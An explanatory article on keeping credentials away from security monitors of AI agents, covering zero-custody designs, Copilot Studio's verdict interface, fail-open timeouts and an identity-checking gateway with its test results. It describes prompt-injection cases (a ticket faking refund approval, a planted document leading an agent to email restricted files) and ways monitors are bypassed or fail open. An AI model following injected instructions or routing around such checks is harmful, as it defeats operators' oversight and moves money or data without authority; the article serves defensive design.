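# Keeping credentials away from the security monitors of AI agents: least-privilege and zero-custody designs

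## How an agent's tool call is authorised, and where a monitor can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Each action is a tool call, and most tool calls go to an outside service that handles payments, email or code. These services act only on requests that carry a credential, which is a secret, such as an API key or access token, that the service accepts as permission to act. Companies that run agents often add a monitor, a component that inspects the agent's tool calls or their results for security. Some buy it from a third party, an organisation other than the one whose agents and accounts the monitor watches. A monitor has to see what the agent is about to do but does not obviously need the credential, which it still receives in some common set-ups because of where it is placed.

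### One refund from start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds. A customer who paid $10.99 writes that part of the order arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund $10. The shop takes payments through a service that accepts an API key. Stripe is a useful example of such a service because it has detailed public documentation.

1. The agent program gives the model the customer's message, together with descriptions of the available tools.
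2. The model answers with the name of a tool and its arguments: the identifier of the original charge, and an amount of 1000, in cents. The answer contains no key, and the model has no need to see one.
3. The agent program fetches the key from wherever the shop stores it and attaches it to an HTTP request. The sample request in Stripe's *Create a refund* supplies the key as the username of an HTTP login, so it travels in a header, while the details of the refund travel in the body.
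4. The program opens an encrypted connection to Stripe, using the TLS protocol, and sends the request.
5. Stripe checks the key and then its own rules. It returns an error if, for instance, the shop has already refunded the charge in full. Otherwise the money goes back to the card that paid.
6. Stripe replies with a record of the refund: an identifier, the amount and a status. The reply contains no key. The agent program passes it to the model, which writes to the customer.

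In step 3, the description of the action and the proof of permission are in different parts of the request, so a component can receive the description without the proof.

TLS hides both parts from anyone between the two ends of the connection. An eavesdropper still learns the network addresses, usually the name of the site, and the size and timing of the traffic. But TLS protects one connection at a time, and the program at each end can read everything sent over it. A proxy is a program that receives requests and passes them on. It can relay the encrypted connection without decrypting it, in which case it learns little more than that the shop is talking to Stripe. Or it can end the connection itself, read the request, including the $10 refund and the key, and open a second connection to Stripe.

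### Keys, tokens and the Model Context Protocol

An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account holder and checks on each request. It is a bearer credential, meaning it works for anyone who has a copy. The harm someone can do with a copy depends on the key's permissions. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system with a full secret key can do anything in the account, including creating charges and triggering payouts. A restricted key allows only the access its owner selects, which is None, Read or Write for each type of resource. Stripe recommends restricted keys especially for agents.

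OAuth is a standard way to grant access without handing over a key. The user signs in to the service, sees what access an application is requesting, and approves it. The service then issues the application an access token, usually with limited permissions and a short lifetime. Most access tokens are still bearer credentials, so someone who steals one can use it without any further secret, but only within its permissions and until it expires.

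The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface that agents use to discover and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes its three parts: a host, which is the application the user interacts with; a client, which sends the tool calls; and a server, which offers the tools and connects to the system behind them.

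The shop could run an MCP server on the same machine as its agent. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, authorisation is optional, and such a server should take credentials from its environment, the named values that the operating system passes to a program at startup. The shop could instead connect to Stripe's own server, which supports OAuth, according to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. OAuth sessions end 14 days after sign-in, however often the client renews its tokens. Agents that cannot use OAuth send a specially labelled restricted key in a header. Stripe announced that this server would reject full-access secret keys from December 2026.

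In the July 2026 revision of the protocol, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call consists of a tool name and arguments. Over HTTP, the credential again travels in a header, outside that message, so a monitor can receive the whole message without the key. A useful monitor needs the arguments because the tool name alone may reveal very little. For example, a refund through Stripe's server uses a general tool for writing data, which also creates coupons and invoices. However, arguments can contain secrets. A server that keeps a shopping basket open between calls returns a handle for it, which the model repeats in later calls. On a server without authentication, that handle is itself a bearer token.

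The authorisation rules in the same revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require a server to check that each token was meant for it. They also forbid token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. A proxy that presents itself to the agent as an MCP server therefore needs a separate credential for any service behind it.

### Where the keys are today

Stripe's *API keys* advises customers to store keys in a secrets vault or, failing that, in environment variables. It warns against putting them in configuration files that developers check into version control.

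In practice, credentials are handled more loosely than that. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files during 2025, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, worked when the company tested them. Part of the cause is that quickstart guides for popular MCP servers show the key inside the configuration file, which developers then publish with the rest of their code. The count covers only public leaks, so it can't be used to estimate how many agents' keys are stored safely in a vault.

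In an attack known as Shai-Hulud 2, malicious software packages collected secrets from 6,943 machines, 59% of them automated build servers. GitGuardian re-scanned the stolen data and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine. The sample covers development machines whether or not they ran agents, but coding agents run on this type of machine.

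An agent can often reach such copies itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and concludes that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. If that user can read the file containing the key, so can the agent.

### Why a valid key is not enough

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, in order to change what the model does. Errico and colleagues give the example of a support ticket with instructions for an agent to gather logs from every data warehouse it can reach and upload them to an outside address. In the shop, an attacker might write in a ticket that a supervisor has approved refunds on the customer's last twenty orders. Since Stripe returns money to the card that paid, the attacker is probably a customer who wants to keep both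 the goods and the money. If the agent acts on the ticket, it sends Stripe well-formed requests with a genuine key, and nothing in them looks wrong unless the shop has set extra rules.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the standard statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. For the refund agent, least privilege means a restricted key that cannot trigger payouts. The principle also applies to the monitor. To judge a refund, a monitor needs the tool name, the arguments and perhaps the ticket. It doesn't need a key that can move money unless its job includes making the call.

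Least privilege is not enough on its own, because Stripe's permissions cover types of resource. A key that can make one refund can make thousands, and telling a proper refund from an improper one requires a check on each call. The second principle, complete mediation, requires that every access to every object be checked for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

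Agents often lack complete mediation. In tests on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), Li and colleagues found that access checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could use the command line to make a file write that the file tool had refused. The shop has the same gap if its monitor checks the refund tool but the agent can also read the key and contact Stripe directly.

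### Deciding and enforcing

Checking a refund involves deciding whether it may go ahead, then holding the request back or letting it through. In access control, the component that decides is called the policy decision point, and the component that acts on the decision is called the policy enforcement point. One program can do both jobs, or they can be split between programs or organisations. The decision point needs information about the call, while the enforcement point needs control over it. The credential has to be available at the enforcement point or further along the path to Stripe.

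Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege also applies here. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different parties can hold the keys and no single accident or breach of trust will open it. A refund that requires both the monitor's approval and the shop's API key follows this principle, unless the monitor also holds the API key.

Splitting the jobs means the enforcing component needs a rule for what to do when no decision arrives. It can fail open and let the refund proceed, or fail closed and stop it. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for refusal as the default supports failing closed, but customers then wait for their money whenever the monitor is down.

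### Four places for a monitor

The closest place for a monitor is inside the agent program. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a refund agent, built with software from the company Portia AI, in which a hook pauses the agent before it creates a refund and asks a person for final approval. A monitor here can see the ticket, the plan and the arguments. It also shares the program's memory, so it can usually read the key. Son (2026) points out in *Governed MCP* that a check inside the agent's process runs with the same privileges as the agent, whereas a separate gateway can sit beyond the agent's reach.

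A monitor can also stand beside the agent, as a service that the agent program queries. Before step 4 of the refund, the program sends the service a description of the planned call and waits for a response of "allow" or "block". The key stays with the shop. This works only if the agent program queries the service every time, describes the call accurately and acts on the response.

A monitor in the network path receives each request, so it can decide whether to allow it and enforce that decision. If the shop's network has no other route to Stripe, the agent cannot bypass the monitor. Errico and colleagues propose a gateway of this kind as a single enforcement point for MCP traffic. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes this position more convenient because a server can request that clients copy chosen arguments into HTTP headers, which a proxy can read without parsing the body. The specification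 warns developers not to mark passwords, keys or tokens for copying, because intermediaries can see headers. But the agent's own credential is already in a header, so a monitor that decrypts the traffic has at least transit access, meaning it can read the key as it passes. It has custody only if it keeps a usable copy after the request is over. Credential brokers, which are proxies that attach the real key on the agent's behalf, have custody by design.

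The last place for a monitor is the tool itself. Stripe lets account owners tag a restricted key as belonging to an agent, and its default rules for tagged keys require a designated reviewer to approve refunds, payouts and changes to account settings before they take effect. Stripe applies these rules to every request made with the key, whichever route the request took. Because Stripe issued the key, no new party learns it. But Stripe lacks context, such as the ticket that prompted a refund or what the agent did in the shop's email system a minute earlier.

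### Why companies buy monitors from outsiders

The shop could write its own monitor, as some companies do, but there are ordinary reasons to buy one. Prompt injections change quickly, and a vendor that watches many customers' agents is likely to see a new one before any single shop does. A company with agents from several suppliers may want one set of rules for all of them, and may prefer a check that the agents' developers do not control. Errico and colleagues add that MCP now lets employees connect an agent to company systems without an engineer, which makes a central point of control more attractive. The three of them work for companies that sell in this market, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their observation about employees seems right.

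Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that many users share, because each shared part is a possible path for information between them. A monitoring company that stores the Stripe keys of five hundred shops is such a mechanism, and one break-in would let a thief issue refunds, and perhaps payouts, from all five hundred accounts. If the company receives only descriptions of planned refunds, the same break-in exposes order details and customers' messages. That is still a serious loss, but the thief cannot use the descriptions to move money unless they contain a secret.

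## What it means for a monitor to hold no credentials

A monitoring company can truthfully tell the shop that it stores no credentials if it receives only descriptions of refunds. It can also say this if its proxy decrypts every request, reads the Stripe key in the header and deletes it a moment later. The shop would want to know which design it was buying, but it can't tell from the claim "we hold no credentials".

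### Five powers

An outside company could have any of the following powers over the shop's refunds without having the others.

1. It can store a credential. Suppose the shop leaves a copy of its Stripe key with a backup company in case its own vault fails. The backup company sees no tickets or refund requests and has no place on the path to Stripe. But it could use the key itself, from any computer, until the shop cancels it.
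2. It can read a credential in transit. Suppose the shop's network sends a copy of each request's headers to a company that checks their format and then discards them. This company sees the key but not the amount or the charge, and since it works on a copy it can't change the request.
3. It can make a holder use a credential. Suppose the shop's server holds each refund until an approval service answers, and the service receives only a reference number and a risk score. It has no key and doesn't know who will get the money, but when it answers yes, the server uses the key.
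4. It can alter requests or results. Suppose the agent program sends encrypted messages to the server that calls Stripe, through a relay that another company runs. The relay company cannot read a message, but it can discard one, and then the customer gets no refund. If it could also read and rewrite messages, it could send the $10 to a different customer by changing the identifier of the charge.
5. It can read the content of the work. Suppose an analytics company receives the day's tickets and refund amounts each night, with the headers removed. It learns what customers bought and what they complained about, but the refunds have already happened.

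In practice, holding one power often gives the holder another. Someone who stores a key with read permission can use it to request the shop's payment records from Stripe. A monitor that can alter results can add instructions to Stripe's reply before the model reads it, and the agent may then issue refunds that the monitor has no key to issue. The agent would be a confused deputy, a component that is induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

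The power to make a holder use a credential also varies in strength. The approval service can release only refunds that the agent has proposed, so a thief who breaks into it must also get the agent to propose a bad one, for example by planting a ticket. A company that can write instructions to the agent can do this directly.

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes the same division. The component that approves requests must never touch credentials, and the component that issues credentials must never make policy decisions. An attacker who takes over the approving component can approve requests but gets no credentials. That component also may not base its decisions on the agent's written justification, which it keeps only for later investigations. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft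 has no formal standing and was due to lapse on 30 September 2026.

### How vendors use the words

The term "non-custodial" comes from cryptocurrency, where whoever holds the private key controls the funds. Google Cloud describes custodial and non-custodial models for agents. In the custodial model, users delegate funds to a third party's agent, which controls a private key. In the non-custodial model, the agent only drafts transactions, and users sign them with their own keys.

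PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls on what agents may do, applied the word "non-custodial" to monitors. Its *Non-Custodial Security* describes a design in which the customer's server works out a payment and sends PolicyLayer the recipient, the amount and the blockchain. PolicyLayer returns a signed yes or no, and the customer's server then signs the payment with its own key. PolicyLayer never receives private keys or API secrets for other services. According to PolicyLayer's *What are Non-Custodial Controls?*, the party that enforces the rules can never move funds independently. A monitor for Stripe refunds could pass this clear test in the same way.

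PolicyLayer's later product, a gateway for MCP traffic, does hold credentials. PolicyLayer's *MCP Authentication* uses Stripe as an example: the gateway holds the real key and attaches it to the calls that its policy allows, while the agent has only a token for the gateway. According to PolicyLayer's *Security is the product*, the company encrypts and stores customers' OAuth tokens, client secrets and API keys. On the same page, the company invites customers to put their agents under policy "without handing over your keys", but customers do hand their keys to PolicyLayer, which keeps them from the agent.

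Other sources use these terms in the second sense from the start. *From Zero Trust to Zero Custody* defines zero custody as a rule that the agent should hold nothing that matters. The agent gets a placeholder, which a broker replaces with the real credential when the request goes out. The essay extends the rule to data, so that a gateway would also replace customers' names and account numbers before the model reads them. It acknowledges that custody then concentrates in the broker and the gateway, which become a single point of failure. EmpowerID's *Keep reusable credentials out of agent context on governed routes* also uses "non-custody" to mean that the agent holds no reusable secret, because a vault on the vendor's platform can hold it instead. EmpowerID does bar its decision component from holding reusable credentials, so a single product can include both a decision component without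 them and a vault that stores them.

IndieGent, a small wallet company, uses the term "non-custodial" most loosely. Its *Security* describes the design as non-custodial because the company moves funds only on instruction and lets customers export their private keys, even though it stores those keys in encrypted form.

Neither "zero-custody" nor "non-custodial" has a standard definition in agent security, and vendors use them for opposite arrangements. The promise that "the agent never sees the key" is useful, because a manipulated agent cannot leak what it doesn't have, but it doesn't specify who else has the key. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, one gateway both checks whether each call is allowed and stores the secrets for it. A company can keep the key from both the agent and an outside monitor by running its own broker to hold the key and sending the monitor only descriptions of the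 calls.

### A working definition

From here on, a zero-custody monitor is one that receives no credential for the tools it watches, whether to store or to use. A monitor with transit access can still qualify, but the vendor has to disclose that access separately.

A monitor is zero-custody only if the company that runs it holds no credentials it can use. An encrypted key counts as a usable credential if the company can decrypt it, but not if only the customer can. A credential with a short lifetime or narrow permissions still counts, although its theft would do less harm. The definition covers the whole company, so a vendor doesn't qualify if its decision service has no keys but another of its services stores them.

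Different kinds of products meet this definition. Pipelock, a proxy that inspects agents' traffic without storing their keys, meets it with transit access. A service that only returns verdicts through Microsoft Copilot Studio's monitoring interface can meet it without transit access. The vendor of a relay inside a hardware enclave has to say whether it means access by the program or by the company running it, because the program may be able to read a key that the company cannot.

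Zero trust sounds similar to zero custody, but it is a rule about verification. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as trusting no system, user or process by default, wherever it sits on the network, and giving each the minimum access that an operation needs. A monitoring company could prove its identity on every request and still store five hundred shops' keys.

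A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, the shop could prove that a refund was under its limit without disclosing the amount. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests that such proofs may eventually show that an action met a policy while keeping the policy secret, but treats this as a specialised technique. Zero-custody monitors don't provide this secrecy, and most need to read the amount, and often the ticket, to work.

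### Logs and kernel tracers

A logging service that stores whole requests, including their headers, has custody of any credentials in them. The shop may never have meant to give the service its Stripe key, but every refund request includes the key, and anyone with access to the log can copy it. Custody lasts until the shop cancels the key or the service deletes the records. If the header carried an OAuth access token instead, custody would end when the token expired.

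OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting records of what software does, warns that capturing all request headers can be a security risk and recommends that tools capture only the headers an operator has explicitly chosen. Credentials can still end up in logs by mistake. The documentation of LangWatch, whose gateway carries requests to AI models, warns that if a client uses the wrong header on certain routes, the gateway forwards the client's gateway credential to Google, where it ends up in request logs. A debugging switch in the same gateway writes the full body of some requests to a log.

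The shop can avoid most of this by removing the credential header and checking the arguments for secrets before a record leaves its own systems. However, careful logging by the vendor is no substitute for zero custody. According to PolicyLayer's *Logs and security*, its gateway logs that a call had arguments called "amount" and "currency" but not their values. The log therefore reveals very little about a refund, but PolicyLayer's database still contains the key used to issue it.

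A kernel-level tracer is harder to classify. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls every program's access to memory, files and the network. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to attach small programs to the kernel that run whenever another program calls a chosen function. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attached such programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt TLS traffic, so it could read an agent's exchanges with its model in plain text. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool recorded the whole sequence, and a second model identified it as an attack. Across three coding tasks, the tool slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

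*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of access to trace later effects. The researchers had an agent schedule a command that the operating system ran when the agent's own process was no longer involved, and their tool linked the command back to the conversation that caused it. Neither tool needs a proxy or any change to the agent.

A tracer can also block requests. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes one that copies up to 16 KiB of each message before the agent's TLS library encrypts it, then holds back the encrypted version until a separate program has scored the text. In a test, three agent programs that handle TLS in different ways each sent a harmless request and then, on the same connection, one containing a secret that looked like a card number. The server received only the harmless request from each program.

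Gopalakrishna describes the enforcing component as holding no key. This is true of the TLS key, since the component never decrypts network traffic. But the text it copies would include the headers of a refund request, which contain the Stripe key. HTTP/2 compresses these headers and his prototype doesn't decompress them, but a tracer could, since decompression doesn't require a key.

A tracer that receives no key and keeps none of what it reads meets the definition of zero custody, but it still has transit access. If it can read any process's memory, it can collect the key without waiting for a refund request that uses it. SUSE's *Is observing TLS traffic through eBPF a security risk?* acknowledges that customers must trust the vendor of such software because it runs with elevated rights. Even a monitor without those rights can often read a coding agent's keys, since Li and colleagues found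 that any process running under the agent's user account can do so.

Saying that a tracer "holds no key" therefore gives the shop almost no reassurance. The shop needs to know what data leaves its machines and who can update the software. If the tracer removes the headers before it reports to an outside company, that company's servers never receive the key, but a malicious update could make the tracer start sending it.

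### Read-only tokens and the monitor's own token

Some monitors check how a company has configured its systems instead of watching individual calls. Bandara and colleagues propose a compliance platform of this kind, and describe its checks as ephemeral and read-only. To run a check, a worker program goes through these steps:

1. It fetches the customer's encrypted credential from the platform's vault and decrypts it in memory.
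2. It makes a fixed set of requests about settings, such as whether the customer removes personal data from its logs.
3. It records each result as passed, failed or untested.
4. It erases the decrypted credential.

The decrypted copy is short-lived, but the encrypted copy stays in the vault for the next check, and the platform can decrypt it whenever a job runs. The platform therefore has custody of these credentials, even though they are read-only.

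Customers on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, instead create a role with read-only permissions, and AWS issues the platform temporary credentials for that role. A unique identifier attached to each role helps stop one customer from tricking the platform into scanning another's account. Using a role is safer than storing a key, because a thief who copied only the platform's database would find no AWS secret in it. But the platform still receives credentials for the account it checks, and it can obtain new ones until the customer withdraws the role, so it isn't zero-custody here either.

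Bandara and colleagues argue that even an attacker who completely compromised the platform could not change customers' AI systems or expose proprietary model content. The claim about changes holds if the permissions really are read-only. The claim about content is weaker because, although the platform's workers request only settings, the design uses AWS's standard ReadOnlyAccess policy, which would also let an attacker read stored files.

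A read-only permission sometimes allows more than reading. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines in isolated packages called containers. Its administrators often gave monitoring tools a broad read-only permission. Helton showed that this permission let a tool run commands in any container on the machines it could reach, and counted 69 affected installation packages. The Kubernetes project closed the report, saying the software was working as intended. But it had been developing narrower permissions for monitoring data, and Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that these were generally available. Kubernetes now advises administrators not to grant the broad permission, even for reading alone. A company deciding whether to give a monitor a "read-only" token should check what the service lets that token do.

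The last case is a monitor that holds only a token for its own interface. A verdict service, for instance, might issue a token to the shop's agent program so that it can recognise the program. Stripe would reject that token, so the service remains zero-custody. Someone who stole it could submit invented refunds and study the answers, but could not move money. The key that a service uses to sign its verdicts is more sensitive, because a thief could use it to forge an approval. Gopalakrishna limits this risk by making each signed verdict valid for one connection, one destination and one use, but a thief with the signing key could still sign a new verdict for each connection the agent opened.

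Anyone who presents a valid token to a broker's interface can have the broker send a refund request to Stripe with the real key attached, provided the broker's policy allows the request. The token therefore works as a Stripe credential for as long as the broker accepts it. A company that stores such tokens for a broker it monitors does not have zero custody, even if it has never seen a Stripe key.

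### Zero custody and least privilege

Zero custody is neither necessary nor sufficient for least privilege, because least privilege compares what a component can do with what its job requires, while zero custody concerns only whether it holds credentials. A scanner that reads the shop's settings directly from Stripe needs a credential, but it satisfies least privilege if its key allows it to read only those settings. A verdict service with no key might receive the full text of every ticket when the amount and the customer's refund history would be enough. A kernel tracer with no key of its own might be able to read everything on the machine.

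Keeping credentials out of a monitor limits what a thief can do after breaking into the monitoring company. If the monitor holds a shop's Stripe key, the thief can steal it and use it from their own computer. Those requests bypass all of the shop's checks and are limited only by the rules that Stripe applies to the key, and they can continue until someone notices and cancels the key. Without a key, the thief has to work through the agent or the shop's server, where the shop can cap the number of refunds per hour, keep its own records and disconnect the monitor.

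Zero custody is also easier to check than most security promises. If the monitor runs on the vendor's servers, the shop can look at which keys it has issued and what data it sends out. The shop has no comparable way to check how carefully a vendor guards a key.

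## Monitors that return a verdict and never touch the request

Microsoft Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents with little or no code, has a well-documented interface for verdict services, which approve or block a tool call before another component makes it. Microsoft announced the interface in September 2025. Customers can connect Microsoft Defender, another company's security product, or a monitor they have written themselves.

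### What Copilot Studio sends before a tool call

Microsoft's guide for developers illustrates the interface with an agent that is about to copy an email to the wrong person.

1. A user asks the agent to email a customer. The agent asks which one, and the user names John Doe.
2. The agent uses a tool to look up John Doe's address.
3. The agent plans an email to that address, with a blind copy to an attacker's address.
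4. Copilot Studio holds the email back and sends a message to the monitor. The message contains the user's latest request, the agent's stated reason for choosing the email tool, the chat history, the result of the lookup, a description of the tool, the two addresses the agent wants to use, and identifiers for the agent, the user and the conversation.
5. The monitor replies that Copilot Studio should block the action. It can add a numeric code and an explanation, in this case that the blind-copy address breaks the rules.
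6. Copilot Studio skips the tool, stops the agent and tells the user about the block.

The message has no field for the email account's credential. It includes a bearer token, but Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, issues that token for the monitor's own web address, so the email service would reject it. Microsoft's setup page calls the login method "secret-less". The customer tells Entra to trust Copilot Studio's identity, so neither side has to store a password for the connection.

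A monitor on this interface can therefore be zero-custody and have no transit access, but the customer still has to check what else the vendor holds. According to *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, CrowdStrike's documentation for its AIDR product, the company asks for only one permission, which is to sign users in and read their profiles. Zenity, another security company, has customers turn on the interface within an existing connection between Zenity and Microsoft's Power Platform, so they would need to find out what that connection can do. Defender customers have little need to check, because Microsoft already hosts the agents and runs their tools. Choosing Defender adds no new company, but it means Microsoft both makes the decision and holds the credentials.

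The reply can only allow or block the whole call. CrowdStrike's product has rules that remove sensitive text from a message, but on this interface those rules only produce a report, and the call goes ahead unchanged. An administrator who chose removal as a milder alternative to blocking would get no protection from it.

Copilot Studio also queries the monitor only before a tool runs. If a tool returns a document that contains a prompt injection, the monitor first receives that text when the agent plans its next tool call. If the agent answers the user without calling another tool, the monitor does not check the answer. The interface also does not cover what Microsoft calls classic agents, which follow conversation flows that a person wrote in advance.

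### What happens when the monitor is late

Copilot Studio gives the monitor one second to answer. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reported that, at launch, Copilot Studio treated no answer within that time as approval. The current behaviour is unclear because the documentation conflicts.

Microsoft's setup page describes a setting for when the monitor responds late or returns an error. By default, the agent continues, and the alternative is to block the request. But according to a note further down the page, Copilot Studio allows the tool call if the monitor hasn't responded within one second. The note doesn't mention the setting. In the developers' guide, a late answer also counts as "allow".

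According to CrowdStrike's documentation and *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, a community guide for financial firms, Copilot Studio applies the customer's chosen setting when a monitor takes longer than one second to answer. The setting probably covers late answers, and Microsoft's other two statements probably describe the default or predate the setting. If so, the monitor fails open by default and fails closed if the customer selects "block". The customer can check this by connecting a test agent to a monitor that waits two seconds before answering.

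The choice between failing open and failing closed matters even with a fairly reliable monitor. Suppose a monitor misses the deadline on one call in a thousand, at random, and the shop's agent attempts a thousand refunds a day. If the system fails open, about one refund a day goes through unchecked. An attacker who can make a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting at least one past the monitor this way. If the system fails closed, about one customer a day is refused a refund only because the monitor was late.

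In practice, failures come in clusters. During an hour's outage, failing open leaves the shop without a monitor, and an attacker may be able to cause the outage or wait for one. Failing closed stops all refunds for that hour, but it is usually better for payments, since the shop can issue the refunds later but may never recover stolen money. Failing open is more reasonable for an agent that looks up opening hours. Copilot Studio's administrators configure monitoring separately for each environment, so a company could put the agents that move money in a separate environment and choose "block" only there.

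Monitors can also fail silently for administrative reasons. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting* describes a mistake in the Entra settings that makes the monitor reject every query as unauthorised. Copilot Studio treats each rejection as an error, and by default agents carry on after an error as if the monitor had approved the action. The guide advises changing this setting to "block" for agents shared by teams and agents that serve customers of regulated firms. Customers without a suitable licence would also lose Defender's real-time protection from 1 July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Transition agent security to Agent 365*.

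Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* provides a test phrase that always produces a block. The company offers it for checking a new installation, but customers could also send it every day to detect whether the connection has since broken.

### What the monitor learns without a key

A monitor on this interface holds no keys but receives a large part of the agent's work. In its launch announcement, Microsoft calls the data sharing "not customizable" and advises companies to turn the feature on only if they are comfortable with it. It also warns that a provider may process or store the data outside the customer's region. A customer who objects to sharing one item, such as the chat history, has to disconnect the monitor.

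Some providers don't need most of this data. CrowdStrike's product analyses only the tool's name and its inputs. It receives the rest anyway, and logs the user's latest message, the conversation history and the inputs. Administrators can restrict the logs to metadata, but CrowdStrike still receives the full data.

Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, an earlier version of the same documentation, includes a sample log record from a fictional human resources application. The record lists a Social Security number as redacted but also contains the original conversation, including the number. The sample doesn't come from Copilot Studio, but it shows why a customer should ask what a vendor keeps after redaction as well as what it detects.

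Microsoft's format also supports providers that use more context, such as Zenity, which analyses the user's prompt, the history, earlier tool results and the agent's reasoning. This context could determine whether the monitor is useful to the shop. A monitor that reads only the tool name and the amount can cap refunds, but it can't distinguish a $10 refund for broken goods from one based on a false approval in a ticket.

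Earlier tool results are the most sensitive part of what Copilot Studio shares with a monitor. Microsoft's security researchers describe a scenario in which an employee plants instructions in a shared document. The instructions lead an agent to open a file of transactions that the employee isn't allowed to read and email it to an outside address. Defender blocks the email. But the interface includes earlier results in each query, so the monitor would probably receive the file's contents while deciding whether to block the email. If the monitor belonged to an outside company, the data would still leave the organisation, though it would go to a company under contract rather than to a thief. The researchers present this and two other scenarios as illustrations and give no detection rates.

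Tool results can also contain credentials, for instance if a customer pastes a password into a ticket. Zenity advertises that it detects "improper secrets handling", which suggests that secrets turn up in this data. The interface has no field for credentials, but it doesn't filter them out of the text.

A company could reduce the exposure by writing its own small service between Copilot Studio and the vendor. The service would receive the full message, delete what the vendor doesn't need, search the rest for secrets and pass it on. It would use part of the one-second limit, and the company would have to keep it running.

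### Checking who asked

Most of these monitors look for signs that a planned action is suspicious. Another approach is to check who is behind the request and what that person may do. Silverfort (2026) brought a product of this kind to Copilot Studio in June, and the design of *aiAuthZ* is public in much more detail. Its gateway by default returns only a verdict, and the agent program makes the call. (An optional credential broker can make the call instead.)

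The gateway relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some data to produce a short tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag. The check runs as follows:

1. Each user shares a secret key k with the gateway. When the user writes a message, their software computes the tag t = HMAC(k, E). E is an encoding of the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if the message does), a random number and the time.
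2. The gateway computes the tag itself and compares the two. It rejects the message if they differ, if the time falls outside a window of 300 seconds by default, or if it has already received the same random number. This last rule stops an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again.
3. The first accepted message ties the session to that user. The gateway then rejects messages in that session from anyone else.
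4. Each tool call has to include the identifier of the user's most recent accepted message. The gateway uses it to find the user's role, such as owner, member or guest.
5. The gateway checks whether that role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the tool has reached its rate limit. By default, it refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
6. It returns its verdict before anything happens. A refusal takes the form of a protocol error, so the agent program can't mistake it for a result from the tool.

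The policy and the keys are on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite its own permissions. Users also can't gain authority by claiming it in a message. If someone without refund rights tells the shop's agent that a supervisor has approved twenty refunds, the gateway still applies that person's own role.

This protection is weaker when the attacker's text reaches the agent through someone who has the authority. Suppose an employee with refund rights asks the agent to work through the day's tickets, and one contains a prompt injection. The employee's message is genuine, so any refund the injection causes has the employee's authority, and only the limits on arguments and rates can stop it.

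### What the tests of aiAuthZ found

The main experiment tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times at different settings for randomness. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous tool call in any run. Models failed in 44 of the 116 completed combinations of model and scenario. One model, Anthropic's Fable 5, refused every attack. Two models refused only 38% of the attacks, and another refused one of the four scenarios it completed. The most expensive model, Opus 4.8, refused half. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls reached a tool.

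This last result was close to inevitable, as *aiAuthZ* acknowledges, because the experiment gave the caller the role of a non-owner and the policy barred non-owners from the tools the attacks needed. The benefit of the policy is that the shop gets the same answer whichever model it uses. A classifier trained to recognise harmful content flagged only four of the eight attacks, since most of them read like ordinary requests.

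A second comparison is better evidence for the signatures. In nine case studies, the full design blocked every attack, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as an authorised user and requested a tool the real user was allowed to use. A rule that ignores identity has to allow that tool to both people or neither. The comparison used a simplified reconstruction of a competing design, so it measures the value of checking identity but doesn't rank the two products.

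The third test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, with two models and 20 attack pairings under each condition. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. However, no attack had fully succeeded without a defence, so the gateway didn't lower the attack success rate. An alternative defence, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, let two attacks succeed with one of the models, but that is too few to say much about the method.

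The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment because the user had never paid that recipient before. This lowered the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed from 100% to 80%. The signatures did not affect the result, since the user's own request had led the agent to the attacker's text. Any system with the same list of recipients would have blocked the same calls. The shop would face a similar choice, because a strict list that stops money from going to strangers also stops the business from paying anyone for the first time.

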